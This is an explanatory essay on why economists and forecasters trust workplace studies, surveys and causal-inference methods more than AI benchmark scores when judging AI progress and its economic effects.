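# Benchmark scores and workplace evidence in economists' reading of AI progress

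## Two kinds of evidence about AI progress

People can judge how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving from its test scores or from what happens when workers use it in their jobs. Test scores have risen quickly for years. Studies of AI at work have found effects that are smaller, more mixed or slower to arrive. Economists and general forecasters tend to give more weight to the workplace studies, and they often reach more cautious conclusions than AI researchers.

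The gap was easiest to see in software in 2025. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test, consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and one of the reports, and has to write a change that fixes the problem (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). By the middle of 2025 leading models managed this well over half the time, though scores varied a good deal with the model and the software around it. Princeton's leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, at 38%. The test's own site, SWE-bench, reports 65% in July 2025 for a 100-line agent (a program that lets a model take actions such as running code).

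That same month, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor.

The trial came from METR (pronounced "meter"), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR is funded mostly by donations and has taken no money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models and it has worked with several of them on risk assessments. METR also builds tests, and its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. That figure had been doubling about every six or seven months, so METR had produced some of the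 most striking evidence on each side.

Both results can be right, and Becker (2025) gave several reasons why in a talk later that year, *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*. SWE-bench checks whether a change passes automated tests, while the people who maintain a project also care whether others can build on it. METR's time horizons compare models with experts who are new to the task, like an engineer in the first week of a job, but the programmers in the trial had worked on their projects for five years on average. A model that is right half the time scores 50% on a benchmark, but a programmer who uses it has to check every answer to find out which ones are right.

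The puzzle has persisted even though newer models have replaced those that first raised it. In July 2026, *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) still described the economic evidence as contradictory: several small-scale studies found that AI raises productivity, a few found that it does not, and figures for whole economies showed little effect, even though the models were almost certainly improving. It proposes that this is because the tests are a poor match for the tasks of the economy. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reviewed 28 cases of AI use in education, healthcare and software engineering, and found that systems with strong scores often failed to be reliably useful. These cases can show that such failures happen, but they can't establish how common they are.

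### How the methods work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, the same for every model, with a scoring rule. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. In most benchmarks the model works without an employee's help, and no employer needs the work it produces.

A randomized trial of an AI tool uses chance to decide which workers or tasks get it. In METR's trial, each programmer first listed real jobs that needed doing, and chance then decided whether they could use AI on each one. Other trials randomize workers instead of tasks. Randomizing makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If their results then differ by more than luck would explain, the tool is the likely cause.

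Companies rarely choose at random which workers get a new tool, but they often introduce it in stages, to one office or team at a time. Economists use these staged rollouts to estimate the tool's effect on output. They take the change in output among workers who already have the tool and subtract the change over the same months among workers who are still waiting for it. The estimate is fair only if output would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the tool. It would be wrong if, for example, managers gave the tool first to teams that were already improving.

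In firm surveys, managers report whether their company uses AI and what they think it has done for sales, costs or staffing. These surveys can cover thousands of companies across every industry, which no experiment could, but they collect opinions.

Trials and rollouts usually report a percentage effect. Becker and colleagues define theirs as

(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

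so −50% means that tasks took half the time, 0% that AI made no difference, and +100% that they took twice as long. Changes in time and changes in output are not mirror images. A task that takes 50% less time means 100% more work per hour, and one that takes 19% more time means about 16% less. Anyone who compares studies has to check which of the two each study reports.

Chance decides which tasks go into which group, so a repeat of the same trial would give a somewhat different number. The 95% confidence interval shows how much chance could matter, and for the 19% slowdown it runs from 2% to 39%. Strictly, 95% means that if researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation of the slowdown, but it is too wide to distinguish well between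 a trivial slowdown and a severe one. An interval from −5% to +43% would have been compatible with no effect, but it would not have shown that there was none. The interval accounts only for chance, so it does not reflect whether the researchers studied unusual people, measured the wrong thing or used a model that is now two years old.

### What each method can miss

In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The report briefly compares four sources of evidence: benchmarks, trials, data from wide deployment, and surveys.

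METR describes benchmarks as standardized and easy to repeat. They are fairly expensive to build but cheap to rerun, so researchers can test each new model within days of its release, or check whether changing one detail of the set-up matters. But scores tend to overstate what models do outside the test, the tasks lean toward those that are cheap to grade, and nobody has a good way to convert a score into a quantity such as hours saved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that a model may have memorized some of the answers.

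Trials offer careful control, and METR calls them "perhaps highly externally valid", meaning that their results may carry over well to real work. The "perhaps" matters because sixteen programmers on large, mature projects are a narrow slice of the profession, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from them. Trials are also expensive, and may become more so as AI improves, because half of the tasks still have to be done without it. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of developers were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair among the tasks that enter a trial, but it cannot correct for the tasks developers hold back.

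Deployment data are the records that AI tools and workplace software leave behind. They are huge, fairly cheap to collect and cover all sorts of work. CircleCI, whose software automatically builds and tests other companies' code, looked at 28 million runs of its system. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that activity rose 59%, but the median team's activity on the main version of the code, which leads to the finished product, fell 7%. No experiment could cover that many teams. But these records don't show what the same teams would have done without AI, and teams that take up new tools early probably already differ from the rest, a problem known as selection bias. The choice of what to count can also mislead. Becker and colleagues point to earlier studies that found gains of 14% to 51% in lines of code, saved changes or proposed changes. All of these can rise without any more work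 getting done, if AI writes longer code or people split the same job into smaller pieces.

Self-reports are cheap and broad, and they can cover things that leave no record. Companies can also easily survey their own staff. But respondents have to guess how a month without AI would have gone. METR knows of only one study that compared self-reports with experimental results for the same people. In that study, METR's own 2025 trial, programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, and they were wrong by about 40 percentage points. It would be premature to discount every survey by that amount. Surveys do usually show bigger gains than experiments, but METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so some of the difference may be real progress in the models.

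Even with better sampling, gains in speed can overstate gains in value, because people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use it to spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken weeks, even if the project barely needs one. METR's respondents put their typical gain at 3 times in speed and 1.4 to 2 times in value. Trials that time a fixed list of tasks can miss this shift in what people choose to do, and counts of output can make it look like a large gain.

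The most important difference for judging AI progress is that a benchmark usually tests a model by itself, while workplace evidence nearly always describes a person using a tool inside an organization. That tool uses whatever model was current at the time of the study. Even when both kinds of evidence are well made, neither can easily substitute for the other.

### Who the outsiders are

The outsiders in this debate judge AI progress without working in AI research. They are mainly economists, along with general forecasters who predict elections, wars and prices as well as technology. The best of these forecasters, often called superforecasters, have a verified record of unusual accuracy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed both groups, as well as employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers and members of the public.

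Outsiders' views on when transformative AI will arrive are useful because people who build a technology may be too hopeful about it. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, worried that surveys of AI experts lean toward early dates because anyone who engages with such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about the field. Economists also know from earlier technologies how long a useful invention can take to change an economy.

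Economists' forecasts of AI's economic effects are hard to interpret because, as Karger and colleagues point out, they are necessarily forecasts of both how capable AI becomes and how far it spreads. An economist who expects unremarkable growth may think that AI will stall, or that it will be highly capable but firms will be slow to use it. To separate these two factors, Karger and colleagues gave their respondents scenarios that described only what AI could do by 2030, and told them that regulation, social norms or trouble with integration might delay its use.

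Some outsiders also take AI seriously. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced a statement by leading economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, calling for urgent preparation for the effects of far more powerful systems. One of the statement's four organizers, the economist Tom Cunningham, is on METR's technical staff, so the outsider and insider groups overlap somewhat.

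### Two meanings of "transformative"

The word "transformative" is ambiguous in the same way. Karnofsky, who was then choosing which AI work the grant-maker Open Philanthropy should fund, defined transformative AI twice. His rough definition, based on effect, is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is a very high bar, and Muehlhauser found in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most readers underestimated it. He explained that the industrial revolution changed measures of human well-being far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

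Karnofsky's more detailed definition is based largely on what AI can do. AI would qualify if, for example, it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of a human worker. It would also qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that sets off such a transition. He added that systems able to work unaided might not actually do so, and that neither definition strictly implies the other.

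Economists tend to define transformative AI by its effect. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, to at least three to five times its historical average. EIG (2026), a think tank, discusses a much smaller change, a rise of about half in annual US productivity growth, from 1.5% to 2.2%, though the two productivity measures may not be identical. EIG also leaves open how much of the rise is due to AI, since the acceleration began when investment in AI was still small.

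AI can have much less effect than its abilities would suggest. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) tested AI agents on scenarios built from a US government database of occupations, and found that people were using AI for a smaller share of work than the share of scenarios the agents completed correctly. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, describe work by the economist Ben Jones on why such a gap might last. Even with unlimited machine intelligence, he argues, physical experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt would still hold back innovation. Conversely, Karnofsky imagined systems that fall short of humans in many ways but still transform the world by speeding up a few important areas of science.

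Forecasts can differ by decades depending on whether they date AI capability or its economic deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a large survey of experts whose median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". The report explains that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey also worded the two questions differently, so the 69-year gap is a poor measure of how long deployment takes. Still, it is a mistake to quote 2116 as the experts' date for powerful AI, or 2047 as their date for an economy without human labor.

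Benchmark scores and workplace evidence can both be used to predict what AI will be able to do and how it will have affected the economy, but each may be a better guide to one than to the other. Benchmarks could track ability well and still be of little use for predicting national output. Similarly, a trial in which AI slowed people down could be sound evidence about work in 2025 but provide almost no information about the models of 2027.

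## What economists and general forecasters believe about AI capability

An economist can be skeptical about AI's impact and still expect it to become extremely capable. Economists have a reputation for doubting AI, and Ben Casselman of the *New York Times*, whom Wladawsky-Berger quotes, wrote that they had often discussed its impact with "a skepticism bordering on dismissiveness".

People who give benchmark scores less weight than AI researchers do may believe one or more of three things. They may think that AI is less capable than its scores suggest, for example because the tests leave out the hardest parts of a job. They may think that AI is as capable as its scores suggest, but that firms will take years to turn its abilities into output. Or they may think that the scores are poor evidence of capability either way, which alone is no reason to think that AI is weak.

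These beliefs should produce different forecasts. Doubt about capability should make people predict slow progress in what AI can do. Doubt about AI's effect on output should make them predict impressive AI but fairly ordinary growth. Doubt about the evidence should leave them very uncertain, and a new benchmark record should barely change their minds.

Some economists doubt only how quickly AI will affect the economy. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think its capabilities are already exploding. They cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. But they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline.

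### A survey that asked about capability and growth separately

The best evidence on whether other economists think this way is the survey by Karger and colleagues, a project of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public completed it. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies, and the rest did policy research. The survey took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour.

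Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios for the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days. Largely autonomous laboratories make rapid improvements to technologies such as solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
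- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can shorten years of research to months or even days.

An ability counts only if AI has it at no more than the cost of a human professional and about as reliably. Karger and colleagues found that economists and AI experts gave very similar answers:

| Group | Slow (average) | Moderate or rapid (average) | Rapid alone (median) |
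|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 61% | 10% |
| AI experts | 38% | 62% | 15% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 55% | 10% |
| General public | 41% | 59% | 19% |

This is evidence against the idea that economists doubt AI's abilities. They also expected AI to speed up the programmers in METR's 2025 trial. Superforecasters were somewhat more doubtful, and they have underestimated progress on benchmarks before. But even the slow scenario describes more capable AI than existed in 2025, and part of it already looks too cautious, since AI was solving difficult open problems in mathematics by autumn 2026.

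The economists' growth forecasts were much more modest. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year to 2030, barely above the recent average of 2.4%, and by 3.3% if the rapid scenario came true. Economists also expected workers to use generative AI for only about 10% of their hours in 2030, or 24% in the rapid scenario, even though AI could then do most jobs better than people.

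Their most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Economists also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centers, as well as aging populations and trade wars, which could offset some of AI's benefits. These are mostly doubts about output, and they are compatible with taking benchmark scores at face value.

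The survey's design limits what the agreement about capability shows. Respondents forecast which scenario a panel of experts would most often choose at the end of 2030, rather than forecasting AI's abilities directly. They also saw the average answers of an earlier panel, which had given 30% to slow progress, 48% to moderate and 22% to rapid. The economists' own average for moderate progress was 47%, so seeing those answers may have brought the groups' forecasts closer together. None of the scenarios describes stagnation, so anyone who expected AI to stop improving had to choose "slow".

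Wording can greatly change the answers in this kind of survey. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) cites an earlier study by the same institute on the risk of human extinction. The median estimate in that study was about 750,000 times lower when respondents gave odds in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events for comparison than when they gave a percentage. Estimates near 50% are probably less sensitive to wording than estimates of extinction risk, but 61% is still not a precise measure of what economists believe.

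### Splitting up the disagreement

Karger and colleagues also wanted to know whether growth forecasts differ mainly because of beliefs about AI's abilities or about their economic effects. To find out, they asked each respondent for a low, middle and high forecast of growth, both overall and in the rapid scenario, and fitted a bell curve to each set of answers. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one alternative and worked out what each person's answers implied about growth in that case. Then they pooled the forecasts and split their variance, a measure of how spread out they are, into four parts:

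total variance = uncertainty about growth within a scenario + disagreement about growth within a scenario + uncertainty about which scenario will happen + disagreement about which scenario will happen

Most of the spread in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 (78.7%) comes from individual economists being unsure what growth would be, even if they knew how capable AI would become. Their uncertainty about capability itself accounts for another 4.9%. Disagreement between economists about AI's economic effects accounts for 16.1%, roughly fifty times the 0.3% that comes from disagreement about capability. Karger and colleagues found the same pattern for other groups and other outcomes, such as employment and inequality, and concluded that experts disagree mainly about the economics.

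Despite the 0.3% figure, economists disagree about AI. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 7% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because, on average, they expect the rapid scenario to add only about one percentage point to growth. Other things being equal, an economist who gives it a 20% chance will forecast about 0.13 points more growth than one who gives it 7%. If they expected it to add 20 points, the difference would be 2.6 points.

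Karger and colleagues give an example in which one forecaster assigns the rapid scenario a 40% probability and expects it to add 6 points to growth, while another assigns it 10% and expects 3.6 points. Disagreement about how likely the scenario is accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about its effects accounts for only 3%. So the calculation measures how much beliefs about capability matter to a group's growth forecasts, given what that group believes about economics.

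Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also wrongly counts disagreement about which is more likely as disagreement about economics. This probably doesn't change the result much, because economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart.

### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compared published forecasts, including a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), he found that almost all economists expected an effect below 3% a year, while AI insiders expected much more, in some cases as much as 30%.

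Cunningham concluded that the two sides disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve, and less about its current economic effect, how quickly firms would adopt it, or how easily AI services could replace human ones.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) can illustrate his point, because it puts different paths for AI into a single model of the US economy. AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 on the most modest path, but growth reaches 15% a year on the most extreme one. So people can share a theory of the economy and still make very different forecasts. On the extreme path, though, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. That requires firms to use AI as well as AI to be capable, so the example does not completely isolate capability.

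*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of US adults and employees of Anthropic, where the research was done. 91% of the employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. But in both groups, people who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to have similar ideas about how AI affects jobs but very different ideas about how capable it will become. Because the survey compared employees with the general public, it doesn't show that economists and AI insiders share an economic theory.

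### How both can be right

Much of the conflict comes from who was in each study. Cunningham compared forecasts that people had chosen to publish, including some by the most prominent believers in rapid change. As examples of such views, Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote of 30% or more in his essay "Situational Awareness". The AI experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues were far more cautious. Their median growth forecast for the late 2040s was 5.3%, even in the rapid scenario.

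Karger and colleagues sent more than 2,000 invitations to people at AI companies, and only the 30 who completed the survey are represented, so this may have been an unusual group. A superforecaster who took part suggests in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that the employees who expected the least from AI may have been the most willing to take time away from their work. Nobody has tested this, but Karger and colleagues accept that they may have missed people with the most extreme beliefs. If so, they measured disagreement among relative moderates, while Cunningham described the gap between moderates and enthusiasts.

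The scenarios also stop at 2030. Two people can agree about AI in 2030 but expect very different AI in 2040, if one of them thinks it will start building its own successors. Karger and colleagues' method would count the resulting difference in their forecasts for 2050 as a disagreement about economics. In a related survey, for example, the superforecaster gave the rapid scenario a 49% chance and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. This forecast depended little on whether progress to 2030 was moderate or rapid, because the superforecaster expected AI and robots to replace most human labor during the 2030s either way.

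*FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* also questions whether capability and adoption can be separated over such a long period. Economists usually think of adoption as happening within existing firms, which can be slow to retrain staff and reorganize. But AI that can run a company could start new firms that compete with the old ones, without waiting for anyone to adopt it. Greater capability would then be a reason to expect faster adoption. Economists could reply that new firms still need customers, permits, power and equipment. Whether these would slow AI-run companies as much as ordinary ones is a question about both AI and economics.

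Respondents may also have been anchoring, or staying close to a number they had just seen. The survey showed them a graph of past growth next to each question, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered the forecasts. In February 2026 a separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey. The median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, double the figure in the main study, but the median growth forecast to 2030 was still 2.5%. These economists may have believed that more capable AI would make little difference by then, or both groups may have been anchored to the same history.

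Surveys can ask people about AI and leave a model to calculate growth. According to a Korean summary of Sacher and colleagues' research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the median US adult's answers imply growth of 5.4% in 2030 when put into Anthropic's economic model. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, the median was 2.4%. The surveys used different people and questions, and the model may be wrong, but the gap suggests that a growth forecast can be a poor guide to what someone believes about AI.

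None of these studies measured how far economists trust benchmarks. Karger and colleagues described their scenarios in terms of tasks, so respondents could think rapid progress likely without trusting benchmark scores. Some evidence suggests that people on both sides find the available arguments weak. An Asterisk essay describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. At first the median superforecaster said 5% and the median AI expert 25%. The organizers rewarded participants for explaining their reasoning and for predicting the other group's answers, but by the end the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the AI experts' had not changed. In a follow-up, 22 people spent 20 to 80 hours each studying the opposing arguments, and their forecasts did not converge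 either. According to the essay, weak evidence should not change anyone's mind very much, so people fall back on starting beliefs formed over a lifetime of experience that mostly has nothing to do with AI.

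## Why economists ask for causal evidence

Economists' standards for causal evidence come largely from failures in their own field. In the early 1980s they relied mainly on regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding other measured factors constant. This gives the factor's true effect only if researchers have measured everything else that affects the outcome and is related to that factor. Economists could rarely be sure they had, and researchers who controlled for different factors could reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

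### Leamer's complaint

Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, compared the economist to a farmer who notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost, and concludes that bird droppings raise yields. A second farmer uses the same data to credit the shade. They can't tell from the data who is right, because the plots with more droppings also have more shade. An agricultural experimenter avoids the problem by choosing at random which plots get fertilizer.

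Leamer's main example was the death penalty. He used figures from 44 US states in 1950, and a regression with all his variables suggested that each execution prevented 13 murders. He worked out what researchers with different beliefs could have found by leaving out or combining the variables they thought doubtful. Someone who was sure only that punishment mattered could find that each execution prevented anywhere from about 1 to 23 murders, while someone who blamed murder on poverty could find anything from 26 prevented to 12 caused. Leamer thought any conclusion from these data was "too fragile to be believed".

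More data of the same kind would not have helped much, because there are two sources of uncertainty:

total uncertainty = sampling uncertainty + uncertainty about bias

Sampling uncertainty shrinks as the data grow, but uncertainty about bias stays the same. Leamer imagined a room full of people measuring a coin with rulers. Three more rooms of people would halve the calculated error, but at some point it makes more sense to buy a micrometer.

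Economists are not necessarily impressed by huge data sets such as CircleCI's, because estimates from them may be badly biased even though they have very little sampling uncertainty. METR's 2025 trial was less prone to bias, but its small size left much more sampling uncertainty.

### LaLonde's test

Leamer wanted researchers to report how far their conclusions depended on their assumptions. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, LaLonde (1986) instead checked the usual methods against a real experiment. In the mid-1970s, a US program called the National Supported Work Demonstration guaranteed jobs for 9 to 18 months to disadvantaged people chosen at random from qualified applicants. In 1978, after the program, the men who had taken part earned $886 more than those in the control group.

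LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from a national household survey, as an evaluator without an experiment might have done. The surveyed men had already been earning far more than the participants, so the program seemed to have cut earnings by about $15,600. Adjusting for age, schooling and race still left an apparent loss of $8,067.

Choosing a more similar comparison group did not always solve the problem. For women in the program, LaLonde found a survey group with similar characteristics and nearly the same prior earnings. The comparison passed the usual statistical checks, but the estimated benefit was about $2,100 higher than the experimental figure of $851. He concluded that evaluations like these could contain "large and unknown biases".

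Imbens and Xu (2025) describe this verdict as "sharply negative", but it applied only to the methods LaLonde examined, and he had only one year of earnings data from before the program. The experiment was also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval for men runs from a loss of about $50 to a gain of about $1,800, which rules out a loss of $8,000 but not the possibility that the program had no effect on their earnings.

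### The credibility revolution

In 2010 the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke wrote that empirical economics had undergone a "credibility revolution", which they attributed mainly to better research design. Economists had increasingly run experiments or looked for events that resembled them, such as a lottery for school places or a law that changed in one state but not in its neighbor.

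Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *Causal Claims in Economics*, measured how far causal research designs have spread in economics. They used an AI model to extract the claims in 44,852 working papers, which are drafts circulated before journal publication, and to record the evidence for each claim. In the average paper, the share of claims backed by one of these designs rose from 7.7% in 1990 to 32.6% in 2023. Randomized trials appeared in 0.8% of papers in 2000 and 8.0% in 2023. Garg and Fetzer recorded which methods economists used but did not judge whether the claims were true.

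Economists also have a career reason to care about causal evidence. Garg and Fetzer found that papers with twice as many causal claims were about 12% more likely to appear in one of the five leading journals, while papers with more claims of other kinds were about as likely to appear there, or slightly less likely. This is only a correlation, and economists who run experiments may have other advantages.

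The credibility revolution has gone further in some fields than in others. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2024), in *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields*, searched working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research for mentions of experiments and similar methods. In 2024, about 55% of papers in applied microeconomics, which studies people, firms and particular markets, mentioned them, compared with a little over 30% in macroeconomics and related fields. Garg and Fetzer found a wider gap between health economics, where 41.9% of claims since 2000 have had causal support, and macroeconomics, where 12.9% have.

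Forecasting national growth is part of macroeconomics, where experiments are rarely possible. An economist might therefore insist on a trial before believing that AI speeds up programmers, but forecast GDP from historical averages and a theoretical model. The demand for causal evidence can explain caution about AI's effects at work so far much better than it can explain a forecast of 2.5% growth.

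### Potential outcomes and selection bias

Economists define the causal effect of AI on a worker as the difference between what the worker would produce with AI and what the same worker would produce without it at the same time. These two outputs are called potential outcomes. Nobody can observe both for one worker, because the worker either has AI or doesn't. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), Deaton and Cartwright explain that researchers can still estimate the average effect over a group.

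The obvious method is to compare people who use AI with people who don't. This comparison mixes two things:

users' average output − non-users' average output = average effect on users + selection bias

Selection bias is the difference that would have existed anyway. It equals what users would have produced without AI, minus what non-users produce without AI. With Y₁ for output with AI, Y₀ for output without it, and E for an average, the formula is

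E[Y₁ | users] − E[Y₀ | non-users] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | users] + (E[Y₀ | users] − E[Y₀ | non-users])

The right side simply subtracts and then adds back the users' average output without AI. That is the one number nobody can observe.

For example, suppose that ten people answer customer inquiries, and that AI would let each of them handle two more a day. The four best workers start using it first:

| Workers | Inquiries a day without AI | Inquiries a day with AI |
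|---|---|---|
| Four best workers, who use AI | 20 (not observed) | 22 |
| Six other workers, who do not | 14 | 16 (not observed) |

Users handle 22 inquiries and non-users handle 14. AI caused 2 of the 8 extra inquiries, and selection bias accounts for the other 6. A manager could truthfully report that workers with AI handle 57% more inquiries, even though AI raised their output by only 10%.

Selection can also hide a benefit. If the six weaker workers had taken up AI instead, users would have handled 16 inquiries and non-users 20, and a useful tool would have looked harmful. LaLonde's comparison with the household survey made the program look worse than it was for the same reason, because the program had recruited people who were struggling to find work.

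### Ways to remove the bias

Randomization makes selection bias zero on average, but not in every trial. Leamer stresses this point, as do Deaton and Cartwright. Suppose the company gives AI to five of its ten workers at random. In about half of the possible assignments, the four best workers split evenly between the groups and the company measures the effect of 2 exactly. In about a quarter, the tool seems to reduce output, and in another quarter its benefit looks more than twice as large as it is. Serious imbalances are less likely in larger trials.

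Economists use **difference-in-differences** to analyze staged rollouts. If the best workers improve from 20 inquiries to 23 after getting AI, while the others improve from 14 to 15 without it, the estimated effect is 3 − 1 = 2. This removes the permanent skill gap between the groups. But if the best workers would have improved by 2 anyway, the real effect is only 1. When LaLonde applied this method to the men in his study, the apparent loss of $8,067 became a gain of $425, much closer to the experimental result. However, the trainees were younger than the men in the survey, so their earnings would probably have grown faster anyway. After adjusting for age, the estimate was a loss of $749.

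**Instrumental variables** rely on something that changes whether people use a tool but affects their output in no other way. A company might email an invitation to try AI to a random half of its staff. Suppose 60% of those who get the email use AI, compared with 20% of the rest, and the emailed group handles an average of 0.8 more inquiries per person a day. The email raised AI use by 40 percentage points, so the estimated effect of using AI is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 more inquiries a day. This estimate applies only to people who used AI because of the email, and it would be wrong if the email also contained useful advice about answering inquiries.

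### From causal evidence to distrust of benchmarks

None of these economists was writing about AI benchmarks, but their standard does lead to a fairly simple argument for distrusting them:

1. AI's economic importance depends on how it changes outcomes such as output, costs and wages.
2. To measure such a change, researchers have to compare what happens with AI with what would have happened without it.
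3. A benchmark has no worker, no comparison without AI, and no economic outcome.
4. A benchmark score therefore does not measure AI's economic effect.
5. Benchmark scores therefore deserve little weight as evidence of AI progress.

The claim that benchmarks lack all these things is mostly right. METR's time horizon does involve people, but it compares a model with a person rather than a person's work with and without the model. A company that knows only a model's score on SWE-bench Verified can't tell whether buying access to the model would lead to more finished software or just more code to review.

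A benchmark score therefore doesn't measure economic effect, but it follows that the score doesn't measure AI progress only if progress means economic effect. Someone who wants to know what AI can do has much less need for a comparison without AI. On SWE-bench Verified, the score without a model would be zero because none of the bugs would be fixed. When researchers give two models the same tasks and the same supporting software, selection by workers can't bias the comparison. In that narrow sense, a benchmark is better controlled than most workplace studies, though its tasks may not represent the ability that people care about.

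Even for economic questions, evidence can be useful without being a causal estimate. Leamer gave the example of diet and heart disease. Before anyone ran a trial of low-cholesterol diets, researchers knew that Japan had less heart disease and less cholesterol in its food than the United States, and that pigs on high-cholesterol diets developed blocked arteries. Neither fact was conclusive, since the two countries differ in many other ways and pigs differ from people. But he argued that researchers ran the trial only because such evidence had already persuaded someone. Benchmark scores can similarly give a reason to expect an effect, and to pay for a trial, without showing how large the effect will be.

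### What a trial leaves open

Deaton and Cartwright argue that randomized trials deserve no special status, and that the best method depends on the question and on what people already know. A trial estimates the average effect among its participants, who are often the people who were available and willing. Applying the result to anyone else requires a separate argument, which researchers often make much less carefully than they ran the trial.

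One of Deaton and Cartwright's examples is the RAND health insurance experiment, which found that people's medical spending fell by 0.1% to 0.2% for each 1% increase in their out-of-pocket costs. Health economists have since treated this figure almost as a constant. But Deaton and Cartwright cite later work arguing that recent studies do not reproduce it and that even the original evidence for it may be weak.

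Deaton and Cartwright also borrow a story from the philosopher Bertrand Russell about a chicken. The farmer feeds her every morning, so she expects food whenever he appears, but on Christmas morning he wrings her neck. They add that a randomized trial would have led her to the same wrong conclusion. She had plenty of good evidence that the farmer's visits led to food, but she did not know why he was feeding her.

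Participants' behavior can also distort a trial's results after random assignment. Medical researchers often hide who has received the real drug, but programmers know whether they are using AI, and this may change how hard they work. Deaton and Cartwright note that such knowledge doesn't always cause bias, but researchers can't assume that it is harmless. Participants may also refuse their assigned treatment, or keep some of their work out of the study, as developers did in METR's follow-up.

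Other researchers disputed parts of this critique. The statistician Senn (2018), in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain*, thought the critique repeated some invalid objections to randomization, but he much preferred its discussion of how results generalize. Imbens, in *Comments On*, was more optimistic about how economists use experiments in practice. Cook (2018) set out to organize and extend the critique, and listed 26 assumptions that a single experiment has to meet to count as a "gold standard".

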